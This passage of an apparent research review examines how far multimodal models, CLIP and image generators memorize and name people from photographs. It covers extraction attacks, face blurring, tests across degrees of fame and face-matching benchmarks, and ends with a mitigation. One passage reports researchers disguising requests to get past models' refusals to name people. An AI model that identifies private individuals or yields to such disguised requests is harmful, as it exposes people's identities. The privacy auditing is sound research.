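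where M is the CLIP score, the sum runs over the person's photographs, and the expectation is over the captions that the language model writes. Webster and Furon also subtracted the scores for photographs of other people, which favored captions that fit this person in particular.

For photographs of John Kerry, the early captions described other American politicians. In general, the captions eventually gave the right profession, and after that only the names changed. In the best case, the true name appeared for 12.7% of the people. That share is modest, but the language model had no access to the pictures and was not given the names, so only CLIP's scores guided it to them.

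The other way is to give a large multimodal model one photograph of the person and collect the names it outputs. Three of the four models refused plain requests to name people, so Webster and Furon had to disguise their requests. They collected about ten names per person, mixed these with 10,000 other names, and applied the extraction attack with CLIP to filter out names that the multimodal model had made up.

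| Model | True name somewhere in the output | Names extracted at 95% precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o's figure of 52.5% counts a correct name anywhere among about ten answers, so it doesn't measure how often the first answer was right. It also doesn't account for the wrong names, which a user without a filter would have to sort out alone. The 22.3% figure, however, may underestimate what GPT-4o had learned, because the filter is a CLIP model and can confirm only people CLIP can also recognize.

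The 10,000 extra names were essential because some name always ranks first, even on a list of ten invented ones. On a long list, a wrong name will usually rank below another name or lead by too small a margin to count.

All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results show that such models could identify many celebrities from a single photograph, but these results shouldn't serve as an estimate for current products.

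### Naming after training on anonymized captions

Caldarella and colleagues tested whether open models name people in ordinary use, without a list or a filter. They showed five models (two versions of BLIP-2, two of LLaVA, and PaliGemma) 50 photographs of each of 500 celebrities. They used 30 prompts, ranging from general requests for a description to direct questions about who the celebrity was. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right name.

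LLaVA-1.5 had the highest average rate of correct names, 9.6%, when asked direct questions that mentioned a celebrity. When asked only to describe the picture, the models still gave the right name for 0.1% to 1.4% of the photographs, so a user may learn a name without asking for it.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between people. The models rarely named some celebrities and easily named others in every setting. The rate for each person correlated strongly with how often their name occurred in LAION-5B, a public set of five billion image-text pairs. A model with a low overall rate can therefore still reliably recognize a small group of people.

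Removing the surroundings made little difference. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 9.6% to 8.8% with a landscape as the background and to 9.1% with a plain white one. Pixelating the face into a 10-by-10 grid also lowered the rate to 8.8%, and combining pixelation with a landscape background lowered it to 7.6%. For one version of BLIP-2, pixelating the faces raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.4%.

Caldarella and colleagues conclude that this kind of blurring doesn't protect people, and their results support this. But the same results make it less certain that the models were recognizing faces. If the models can identify people nearly as well from a face with hardly any detail as from a clear one, they may be relying largely on hair, build and clothing. A coarse grid also preserves skin tone, the hairline and the rough proportions of a face, which may be enough to identify a very famous person.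 Testing the same images with the face completely covered would have helped to decide between these explanations. The test also included no unknown people, so it can't show how often the models give a celebrity's name to a stranger.

In the last stage of training, when the parts of each model are joined, the data for LLaVA and PaliGemma contained no names of people. For BLIP-2, about 2,000 of more than 114 million captions between them named 142 of the 500 celebrities. Surprisingly, the models with fully anonymized data at this stage did not name people clearly less often. When asked directly who the person was, PaliGemma was right for 7.8% of the photographs and the two BLIP-2 models for 6.9% and 5.2%. This comparison is loose because the models differ in many other ways. Training one model twice, with and without the names, would be a better test.

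Caldarella and colleagues suggest that the image encoder and the language model retain what they learned earlier. If so, this stage doesn't need to teach faces or names, and the anonymized captions don't train the model to forget the names. Training on these captions still teaches the connecting network to convert image vectors, whether of people, guitars or beaches, into input that the language model can use. If this conversion is general enough, it also passes on the information that distinguishes one celebrity from another.

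*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on where in a model the naming happens. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a celebrity, landmark, painting or logo. Partway through the language model's layers, they replaced the vectors from this picture with those from a picture of another subject of the same kind. The model named the substitute subject if the swap came before about layer 20, and the original subject if it came later. The language model therefore processes the image vectors through more than half of its layers before the identity has passed into the part that produces the answer. This fits the idea that naming draws on knowledge already stored in the language model, though it doesn't show how a given vector leads to a given name.

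Later models also name more of the subjects they are shown. On 15,395 pictures from Cohen and colleagues' collection, nearly two thirds of which showed celebrities, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters named the subject in 925 and Qwen2-VL in 3,143. Once a model had named a subject, it could often answer factual questions about it from the picture. LLaVA-1.5 answered 28% of these questions correctly, compared with 45% when the question gave the name in words. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL, at 43% compared with 48%.

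### Blurred faces in the training data

Developers can also hide faces before training. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. By default, its download program blurs faces that a detector has marked, using a method that *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) had applied to a smaller dataset. In one comparison, blurring lowered accuracy on a standard image classification test slightly, from 28.7% to 28.2%.

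The extraction attack still worked on DataComp models. At 95% precision, Webster and Furon recovered names for 29.8% of the people using the larger DataComp model, compared with 38.6% using the model of the same design trained on LAION-2B.

One possible reason is that the detector missed many faces. In a check on 3,293 pictures, it found all the clearly visible faces in 90.5% of the pictures that had any. The remaining 9.5% amounts to many pictures in a collection of this size. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, ran a second detector on 100,000 random pictures and inspected those in which only the second detector had found a face. They confirmed 854 pictures of real people, which scales up to between 100 and 119 million in the whole collection. Most of the faces had an area of less than 20 by 20 pixels, but some were large and clear. In 52 of the 854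 cases, a name appeared in the picture or its caption, which scales up to nearly seven million pictures with an unblurred face and a name. Users can also switch the blurring off.

Another possibility is that the blur was too weak and left enough of the face to learn from. Or the models may have learned people from their hair, clothes and surroundings. To measure how much these clues contribute, Webster and Furon altered their test photographs, which show the head with a small area around it. They made one version cropped tightly to the face and another that kept the whole picture but blurred the face heavily. The table gives the share of names extracted at 95% precision.

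| Model | Faces in training | Original photo | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | Clear | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | Blurred | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | Blurred | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

The attack failed almost completely when the face was heavily blurred, so hair and clothing alone weren't enough to identify people reliably. This evidence is most convincing for the DataComp models because they had processed blurred faces throughout training, so unfamiliarity with blur is unlikely to explain the failure.

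On the tight crops, ViT-G/14 kept more than half of its names, which shows that the face alone is often enough for a model trained on clear faces. ViT-L/14 lost nearly all of its names. It apparently needed to see the hair or the outline of the head as well as the face, although part of the drop may be because tightly cropped faces are unusual pictures for such a model. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the 36.3% for the original photographs is well above the 24.9% in Webster and Furon's main comparison. They conclude that the blurring in training was too weak.

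Their result seems to contradict that of Caldarella and colleagues, whose models named almost as many people when their faces were pixelated, but the tests differed. Caldarella and colleagues' pictures could include the body and clothing, and they counted every correct name regardless of how many wrong ones came with it. Clues outside the face may well be enough for an occasional lucky guess but not for 95% precision.

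*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the identity verification company Persona, also suggests that CLIP's vectors reflect much besides the face. It compared CLIP with three other types of image encoder by covering either the face or an equally large part of the background in two photographs of the same person and measuring how much less similar the vectors became. Covering the background reduced similarity more than covering the face for all the encoders, though CLIP revealed more about identity than the others. This is consistent with CLIP being good at naming people, because the vector for a name can pick out the few features that go with that person, even though the similarity of two photographs depends on everything in them.

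Rubab and colleagues tested CLIP using information drawn mainly from the face. They used templates made by dedicated face recognition software, which largely ignores the background. From photographs of 350 celebrities, they computed a single linear transformation that turns a template into an approximate CLIP vector. They then applied it to templates of 150 other celebrities and compared the results with 500 names. The best version put the right name first for 63.0% of the photographs. Templates can still contain traits such as hair color or glasses, but this is good evidence that CLIP links names to faces themselves. Someone who obtains a gallery of unnamed templates could therefore use CLIP to identify some of the famous people in it.

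### Famous people with many photographs

Two features of these audits limit what they show about everyone else. First, Webster and Furon needed several hundred pictures of each person to get their best results, and somebody who wants to identify a stranger may have only one.

Reducing the number of photographs to ten made little difference at 95% precision, where ViT-G/14 fell from 47.4% to 41.7%. It made much more difference at 99.5% precision, where ViT-B/32 fell from 23.2% to 3.0%. GPT-4o and the models in Caldarella and colleagues' test received one photograph at a time, as did CLIP in the celebrity tests. Using many photographs therefore makes an identification more certain, but a model can often name a celebrity from one.

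A more important concern is that some of the test pictures were probably in the training data with their captions, since VGGFace2's pictures came from a web search and LAION-2B also came from the web. A model may therefore have linked a name to a particular picture without being able to recognize the person in another one. Testing with private snapshots taken after the training data was collected would rule this out.

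The other limitation, that nearly all the people tested were public figures, is harder to overcome. Rubab and colleagues' test of CLIP on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs, suggests how much this matters. They used the number of pictures of a person in the collection as a rough measure of that person's presence on the web. CLIP correctly named people with more than 50 pictures 87.1% of the time. For people with a single picture, who had still been in the news at least once, the figure was 16.0%.

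Private people appear in the training data under their names. Hong and colleagues found a news photograph of a high school student with the name in the caption, and they estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 pictures of real people's résumés, some with a portrait. An attacker could also replace the Wikipedia names with a list of a company's employees or a school's students, and a short list makes the right name easier to pick. This would work only if the model had learned the person's face and name from the few pictures available, and none of these audits tested private people separately.

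## Tests across degrees of fame, from celebrities to private individuals

Researchers usually can't count the captioned photographs of a person in a model's training data, so they compare famous people with obscure ones. Fame is only a rough proxy for the number of photographs, and it doesn't determine who is a private individual.

### Who counts as a private individual

A public figure is someone whose work or office puts their name and face in front of strangers, such as an actor or a senator. Everyone else is a private individual, including people who are easy to find online.

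Studies measure fame in different ways. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone with a biography in the English Wikipedia as a public figure. Hong and colleagues took their list of celebrities from a database of people with biographies in at least 15 languages. *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) ranks people by the number of Google results for their names. A professor whose only biography is in the English Wikipedia would be a public figure in *NAMESAKES* but would not qualify for Hong and colleagues' list.

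Many people fall between celebrities and private individuals. A small-town mayor may be little known elsewhere but appear in dozens of captioned photographs in the local newspaper. An academic may have a staff page, a few conference pages and a portrait that several sites reuse. Either could have enough captioned pictures for a model to learn a face that most people would not recognize.

A person with one viral photograph is the opposite case. Millions may know the face, but the copies all show the same picture, often without a name. Wen and colleagues found, using invented people, that a model learns less about a face from repeated copies of one picture than from different pictures. Such a person may therefore be hard for a model to name in a new photograph. They may also get little protection, even if they never wanted the attention. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) describes a research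 filter that is meant to remove private pictures but keeps internet memes "even if the face is recognizable".

### Ordinary people in the training data

In Hong and colleagues' sample of 100,000 pictures from the web dataset CommonPool, one detector found faces in about 25,000 and the other in about 19,000. At those rates, the full collection of 12.8 billion would have between 2.4 and 3.2 billion pictures with a face. The true number is probably lower because both detectors make mistakes and also count drawings of faces. The number of different people is lower still, since many appear more than once.

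Hong and colleagues did not count how many of these people are private individuals, which would be hard to tell from a picture, but they did search for celebrities. They looked for about 48,000 famous names in the captions and visible text of 12.8 million random samples and found them in about 113,000, or 0.9%. If roughly a fifth of the pictures contain a face, at least 95% of the pictures with faces have none of these names in their accompanying or visible text. Some of those pictures show stock-photo models, lesser-known public figures or celebrities whom the caption doesn't name, so 95% is not an estimate of the share of private people.

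Young children are a clearer case because few are public figures. Among the 854 pictures of real people whose faces CommonPool's own detector had missed, 48 clearly showed a child under 13. This suggests that the whole collection contains about six million such pictures, not counting those of children whose faces the detector found.

A model may not recognize someone whose photos are in its training data. It can't link a face to a name that never appears with it, and a name-detection program flagged names in only about one in ten CommonPool captions, often wrongly. Even with a name, one small face in a group photograph is unlikely to be enough for recognition. But Hintersdorf and colleagues detected some people who appeared fewer than 25 times among 400 million image-text pairs, and an active member of a sports club could appear that often.

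### Drawing a face from a name

*NAMESAKES* covers the widest range of fame so far, though it tests image generators. Alper and colleagues started with about 190,000 people who have an English Wikipedia biography and measured each person's fame by the logarithm of their page views on January 1, 2026. They sampled evenly across levels of fame because a simple random sample would have included few very famous people. After they removed people without a freely licensed photograph showing a detectable face, 1,269 remained, ranging from the singer Shakira, with about 100,000 views that day, to the businessman Remo Ruffini, with ten.

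For each person, Alper and colleagues also made up a similar name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They used four image generators to make four pictures for every real and invented name. Face recognition software then turned each face into a vector of length 1. They measured likeness to the real person as the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the generated faces and the vector for a real photograph.

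The generators produced better likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between fame and likeness ranged from r = 0.36 to r = 0.53 depending on the generator, so fame accounts for 13% to 28% of the variation. A single day's page views are a noisy measure of fame, and English page views miss people who are famous elsewhere. Likeness could well be more strongly linked to the number of training photographs.

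Alper and colleagues also wanted to detect a learned face without having a real photograph to compare it with. They used two measures. Dispersion shows how much the pictures generated for one name differ from each other:

δ = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here eᵢ is the vector of picture i, ē is the average of the vectors, and k is the number of pictures, in this case four. Because all the vectors have length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average similarity between pairs of pictures. If a generator has learned Ruth Adler's face, it should draw much the same woman each time, and with c = 0.8, for example, dispersion is 0.15. If it has only her name to work from, it may draw four different women, and with c = 0.2 dispersion is 0.60.

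The other measure, centroid similarity, compares the average face for one name with the average faces for all other names and takes the closest match:

s_cen = max ê · ê′

where ê is the average vector for the name, rescaled to length 1, and ê′ is the same for another name. Generators tend to draw a generic face for an unfamiliar name, based on the gender and ethnicity it suggests, so two such names can produce nearly the same average face. A learned person's face should stand apart.

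Together, the two measures explained 58% of the variation in likeness for the generator SDXL-Base and 33% to 44% for the other three. The measures can mislead for a particular person, because some generators draw similar faces every time even when they have not learned that person's face.

To test how famous a person must be for a model to have learned their face, Alper and colleagues used the two measures to tell real names from invented ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen real name scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

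| Generator | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The results for the less famous half are still well above chance, so the generators had probably learned some of these people too. For the least famous tenth, the values are between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the generators were merely reacting to the odd spelling of the invented names, since that effect would have appeared for obscure people too.

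The near-chance result for the least famous tenth suggests that these generators can't draw most people at the obscure end of Wikipedia, and most private individuals have even fewer captioned photographs. But the group contains only about 127 people, and a generator could have learned a few of them without raising the group's result much above chance. Results also differed between generators. For the actress Casey Wilson, the two SDXL models produced faces that resembled her, with a similarity above 0.37, while the two Flux models stayed below 0.07.

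### Naming a face is a different test

Identifying a stranger means getting from a face to a name, and *NAMESAKES* tests the reverse. A generator that draws Ruth Adler well from her name doesn't directly help someone who has only her photograph. As with the imitation threshold, a model might also name people whom these generators can't draw.

Rubab and colleagues tested CLIP on news photographs in the relevant direction, from face to name. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of pictures of a person in the collection, from 16.0% for one picture to 28.7% for two or three, 39.4% for four to ten, 51.3% for 11 to 50, and 87.1% for more than 50. They found no level of exposure below which recognition suddenly stops. However, a person with one picture in this collection could have had hundreds elsewhere on the web, so the 16.0% isn't evidence that one photograph is enough.

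### Private details about real and synthetic faces

*PII-VisBench* goes further down the scale and includes faces of people who don't exist. "PII" stands for personally identifiable information. Shahariar and colleagues put together four groups of 50 faces:

- High visibility: globally known people.
- Medium visibility: people with a smaller online presence, such as regional celebrities and academics.
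- Low visibility: real people for whom a reverse image search found next to nothing.
- Zero visibility: synthetic faces made by an image generator.

The researchers asked 18 open models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, 20 questions about each face. The questions covered visible traits such as gender and eye color, as well as names, birth dates, home addresses and passport numbers. Another model then judged which answers were refusals and which of the rest disclosed personal information. The table gives the share of non-refusals that disclosed personal information, for three of the models and on average.

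| Model | High | Medium | Low | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.1% | 27.0% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.0% | 21.8% | 4.6% | 11.2% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 10.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Average of all 18 | 9.10% | 8.86% | 5.34% | 6.46% |

The average falls from 9.10% for well-known people to 5.34% for people with low visibility, which is consistent with memorization. But the average for synthetic faces is 6.46%, higher than for real people with low visibility. A synthetic face has no name, address or birthday, so a model that gives one has invented it. LLaVA-1.5 13B, for example, gave a specific street address for a synthetic face.

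Disclosure therefore doesn't prove recall. LLaVA-1.5 7B disclosed about as much for celebrities as for people who don't exist, so fame evidently had little to do with its answers. The results for SmolVLM 2B fit recall much better, but the type of photograph could explain part of the difference between celebrities and low-visibility people. Many of the celebrity pictures came from the web or a celebrity dataset, while many of the pictures of low-visibility people came from a collection of Flickr portraits.

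Refusals rose from 60.6% for high-visibility people to 69.0% for low-visibility people. The models may have recognized fewer of the private people, rather than being more careful with them. One of the three methods for detecting refusals looked for phrases such as "I am unable", which a model may also use when it doesn't recognize the person.

Shahariar and colleagues checked the models' answers about names and birth dates by hand, using 100 questions from each group. They found seven correct answers for high-visibility people, two for medium-visibility people, and none for low-visibility people or synthetic faces. The correct answers are good evidence that some recall occurred. The zero for low-visibility people is much weaker evidence that no recall occurred, because the researchers had no record of these people's true names or birth dates. They checked answers by searching the web with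 the picture, and they had selected these people because such a search finds almost nothing. If a model had named one of these people correctly, the check would probably have missed it.

### Direct evidence on private individuals

There is very little evidence on private individuals. Hintersdorf and colleagues used only celebrities and other people of public interest, for ethical reasons, and everyone in *NAMESAKES* has a Wikipedia biography. OpenAI used photographs of its employees to test refusals, but such a test doesn't measure whether a model has learned a face. No published study appears to have recruited consenting private individuals and tested whether a model can name them from new photographs.

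Some researchers have used celebrities as a stand-in for people in general. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), which presents a model trained on videos and their subtitles, calls its celebrity tests a "conservative upper-bound" on recognizing anyone else. A model that can't name celebrities is unlikely to name private individuals, so the reasoning is sound in that case. But when a model names most celebrities, the bound is so high that it gives almost no information about private individuals.

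In the closest thing to a volunteer test, an informal one described in a blog post, Woolf (2025) sent several models a profile photo of himself that had been on social media since 2018 and came up in a Google image search for "Max Woolf". GPT-4.1 declined to identify the person, Claude Sonnet 4 described a young man in a gray jacket, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout reported no notable people in the picture. None of the four gave his name. Woolf says he is not notable and doesn't have enough well-annotated pictures online for a model to learn. The test covers one person and one photograph, and a model that reports "no notable people" might still pick the right name from a list.

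A better test would use volunteers' unpublished photographs, a model with public training data, and a count of how often each volunteer's name occurs in that data. It would also need many volunteers, because a model that named none of 100 could still be able to name about 3% of the population, or 1.5 million people in a country of 50 million.

Until someone runs such a test, any conclusion about private individuals is an inference. The controlled experiments indicate that a model can learn to recognize anyone, famous or not, who appears in enough captioned photographs. The tests across degrees of fame suggest that most private individuals don't appear in enough of them, but don't show how many do. The most likely exceptions are people such as the small-town mayor, whose names and faces appear together many times on pages few people read.

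### Wrong names for strangers

A model can also harm people it has not memorized, by giving them someone else's name. This problem is separate from memorization, and progress on one may not help with the other. A model with no memorized identities would pass every test for them but could still name a stranger whenever a user asked. The mistake can affect both the person in the photograph and the person whose name the model gives.

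*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) addresses a case in which web users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" a photograph of a masked agent of the US immigration agency ICE to identify the agent. The mask hid the features needed for identification, so the face Grok generated was invented, and anyone who resembled it could have come under suspicion.

CNN Indonesia's *AI Bikin Orang Tak Bersalah Dipenjara Berbulan-bulan* (2026) reports that police in the United States arrested two innocent men after face recognition errors. The errors came from dedicated face recognition rather than a large multimodal model, but a wrong name from a chatbot could mislead an investigator in the same way.

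Users may also suggest a name and ask the model to confirm it. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests this with 40 recognizable faces, each paired with the name of a different person of the same gender. The open model Kimi-K3 agreed with the wrong name in 10.0% of cases and confirmed the correct name in 87.5%. Qwen3.6-27B never agreed with the wrong name and confirmed the correct one in 82.5% of cases. With only 40 faces, Qwen's result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The models also had a good chance of knowing these faces. They may agree with a suggested name more often when shown a stranger, because they have no memorized name to compare it with.

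Synthetic faces make it easy to measure how readily a model names strangers, because any name it gives them is wrong and no real person has to take part.

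## Face-matching benchmarks and dedicated recognition systems

A model that can match faces can identify someone it hasn't memorized by comparing their photo with labeled photographs that a user supplies. This is more useful the more accurately the model matches faces, especially those of strangers.

### Six datasets and a yes-or-no question

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested 27 open multimodal models on six standard sets of face photographs. Each set had 6,000 pairs of cropped pictures, half showing the same person and half showing two different people, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

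Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest average of the 27 models, at 81.1%. The table compares it with two dedicated recognizers of the same design, one trained on photographs of real people and the other on synthetic faces.

| Dataset | Pairs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Recognizer, synthetic faces | Recognizer, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP-FF | Two frontal views | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
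| CFP-FP | Frontal view and profile | 86.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 75.3% | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| CALFW | Different ages | 72.0% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB-30 | 30 years apart | 66.0% | 90.4% | 98.3% |

On ordinary photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B made about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and the recognizer trained on real faces made about ten. The gap was widest for photographs taken 30 years apart.

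The recognizer trained on synthetic faces beat all 27 multimodal models on every dataset. It was trained without photographs of real people, so it can't have memorized anyone in the tests. Good face matching therefore doesn't depend on memorized identities.

Thirteen of the 27 models averaged below 54%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six datasets, which almost certainly means it gave the same answer for every pair. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 76.6% with 7 billion parameters but 70.3% with 32 billion. Extra training on face-related tasks turned InternVL3-8B into FaceLLM-8B and raised its average from 72.1% to 74.0%.

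These results may overstate how well the models match strangers, because many people in the datasets are public figures. A model that recognizes the same actor in both pictures can answer yes without comparing the faces closely.

### What a threshold reveals

A yes-or-no answer leaves the user no threshold to adjust. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) instead asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two images showed the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores.

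They used 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, a dataset with several photographs or video frames of each person. Each comparison was between two sets of images, with about 20 images per set on average. A model scored every image in one set against every image in the other, and the average of these scores determined the result.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the share of true matches the system misses. For the four models that did best at a false match rate of 1%, the table gives the equal error rate and the share of true matches found at three levels of strictness.

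| Model | Equal error rate | Found at 10% false matches | Found at 1% | Found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 98.0% | 71.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 93.4% | 60.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 88.8% | 53.5% | 26.4% |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 75.1% | 43.3% | 20.5% |

An equal error rate of 5% applies to a single comparison, and a gallery search makes many, so a false match is much more likely. Even at a false match rate of 0.1%, a stranger would match at least one person in a gallery of 1,000 in about 63% of searches, if the comparisons are independent. At the same false match rate, the models would also miss about three quarters of the people who are in the gallery. According to George and colleagues, operators of real systems aim for false match rates between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

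The models did much worse on RFW, a dataset with far fewer images per comparison, where the equal error rate rose to 29.5% for FaceLLM-8B and 34.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Öztürk and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of images, since averaging over many scores reduces noise. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. RFW pairs different people only within the same ethnic group, while more than a quarter of the IJB-C comparisons were between people of different groups, who are usually easier to tell apart. Results for a single snapshot of a stranger would probably be closer to those on RFW.

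### Errors by ethnicity and gender

On RFW, all eight models had their highest equal error rate for African faces. FaceLLM-8B's rate was 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. With 6,000 pairs per group, a 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

These rates use a separate threshold for each group, but a real system would normally use one for everyone. With a single threshold, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate differed between the best and worst groups by 47.8 percentage points, or a factor of 4.76, which implies rates of roughly 13% and 60%. In a gallery search, the risk that the model mistakes a stranger for someone else would depend heavily on the stranger's ethnicity.

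On IJB-C, by contrast, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate for white people, the reverse of what researchers have often found for dedicated systems. The differences were small, however. FaceLLM-8B's rate was 5.5% for white people and 4.7% for African people, and only 670 comparisons were between African people, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. The five models also processed mostly the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

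Equal error rates varied less by gender than by ethnicity. The gap between women and men ranged from 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model can also look fair because it performs poorly on every group. Ovis1.5 had one of the most even false match rates across ethnic groups on RFW, but its equal error rate was 49%, about the same as guessing.

### Matching people whom a model can't know by name

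*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how well models match the faces of people they don't know. The study asked nine open models to compare an ordinary color photograph with an image from another kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera. Border control and surveillance in the dark can require such comparisons. The images came from research datasets of people photographed with several cameras, so the models are unlikely to have learned these people's names.

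For each sensor, the researchers used 1,000 pairs showing the same person and 1,000 showing different people. The table gives results on a dataset of 51 people. EdgeFace is a dedicated recognizer trained on ordinary photographs, and xEdgeFace is a version adapted to other sensors.

| Second image | Qwen3-VL-8B, equal error rate | Qwen3-VL-8B, found at 1% false matches | EdgeFace, found at 1% | xEdgeFace, found at 1% |
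|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | 2.9% | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Short-wave infrared | 12.1% | 13.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Thermal | 28.8% | 4.0% | 30.3% | 82.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B did well at matching near-infrared face images, which look much like gray photographs. A general-purpose model can therefore match the faces of people it has never learned to name. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, did no better than chance on the same pairs.

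This ability was unreliable, though. On a larger near-infrared dataset of 725 people, Qwen3-VL-8B again had an equal error rate of 2.9%, but at a false match rate of 1% it found only 35.1% of the true matches. The steep drop suggests that it gave many pairs the same score, so a slightly stricter threshold excluded many true matches at once. Showing the model one matching and one non-matching pair beforehand raised its near-infrared equal error rate from 2.9% to 8.8%.

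None of these three studies tested a commercial model. The datasets' licenses prevented Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from doing so, and Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did not want to send biometric data to another company. The largest model tested had 38 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen3-VL, dates from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may match faces much better, so the gap between them and dedicated recognizers could already be smaller.

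### How much identity an image encoder carries

Companies also search photographs with an image encoder alone, by computing a vector for each picture and looking for similar vectors. They do this to find duplicate or manipulated images, often because privacy rules keep them from using face recognition. George and colleagues measured how well such vectors distinguish people, testing CLIP, two encoders trained on images without captions (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and one trained to detect copied pictures (SSCD).

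They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear transformation on photographs of 320 celebrities to bring out whatever identity information the vectors contained. They used 80 other people to choose a threshold, aiming for one false match in 10,000, and tested on another 80.

At this threshold, CLIP found 16% to 20% of the true matches on pictures from the CelebA dataset and 3.5% to 14% on pictures from VGGFace2. The other three encoders never exceeded 10%. ArcFace, a dedicated recognizer, found about 94% on CelebA and 71% to 80% on VGGFace2.

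The exact figures for CLIP are uncertain. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. The same work also reports two different figures for one setting, 19.8% in the main table and 7.3% in another. The gap between CLIP and ArcFace is much larger than this uncertainty.

The test by Rubab and colleagues showed that CLIP is nevertheless good at naming celebrities. Choosing from a list is easier than matching at a strict threshold, but a model can evidently memorize many identities without being a good general face matcher.

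CLIP matches faces poorly partly because a face's surroundings affect its similarity scores. George and colleagues used face-swapping software to put another person's face into a photograph. They then measured whether the original photograph was more similar to the altered one or to a different photograph of the original person. For CLIP and the other general encoders, the altered photograph was the closer match even when only a little background was visible. For the dedicated recognizers, the different photograph of the original person was still closer. A search with plain CLIP vectors may therefore return other people in similar settings.

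General encoders also retain less of the face. George and colleagues used four methods to reconstruct a face from its vector alone. Other face recognition software accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions from dedicated recognizers as the right person, depending on the method, but at most 9% of those from general encoders. A leaked collection of CLIP vectors would thus reveal less about people's faces than a leaked gallery of templates, at least to someone using these four methods.

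### Projecting identity out of the vectors

George and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining identity information. Their method assumes that people differ mainly along certain directions in the space of vectors, and it deletes those directions:

1. Take photographs of a few hundred people, 20 of each, and compute a vector for every photograph.
2. Average the vectors for each person. Pose, lighting and background vary between photographs and partly cancel out, so the average mostly reflects the person.
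3. Subtract the average over all people from each person's average. The result shows how that person differs from the rest.
4. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the r directions along which these differences are largest.
5. Remove the part of every vector that lies along those directions, and rescale what remains to length 1.

If the columns of the matrix U are the r directions and I is the identity matrix, the last step turns a vector z into

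z′ = Pz / ‖Pz‖, where P = I − UUᵀ

Suppose vectors have three coordinates and people differ only in the first. One person's photograph has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another's has (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 0, 0.8) for both, and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 0, 1). The two people can no longer be told apart, but the information in the other two coordinates remains. The researchers removed 192 of CLIP's 512 directions.

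The projection lowered the share of true matches found with CLIP from 14.1% to 2.3% on VGGFace2, but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on CelebA. Chance would be 0.01% at this threshold, so the CelebA result doesn't support George and colleagues' description of the results as near chance. When they used a small neural network instead of the linear transformation, the projection lowered the share on CelebA from 26.9% to 0.5%. A neural network should be able to find at least as much identity information as a linear method, so the 0.5% result may reflect a weak test.

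The projection did little damage to CLIP's other abilities. On two image classification tests, CLIP's accuracy was 98.3% and 100.7% of the original. A projection computed on one dataset also mostly worked on the other, so a company wouldn't need photographs of its own customers to create one.

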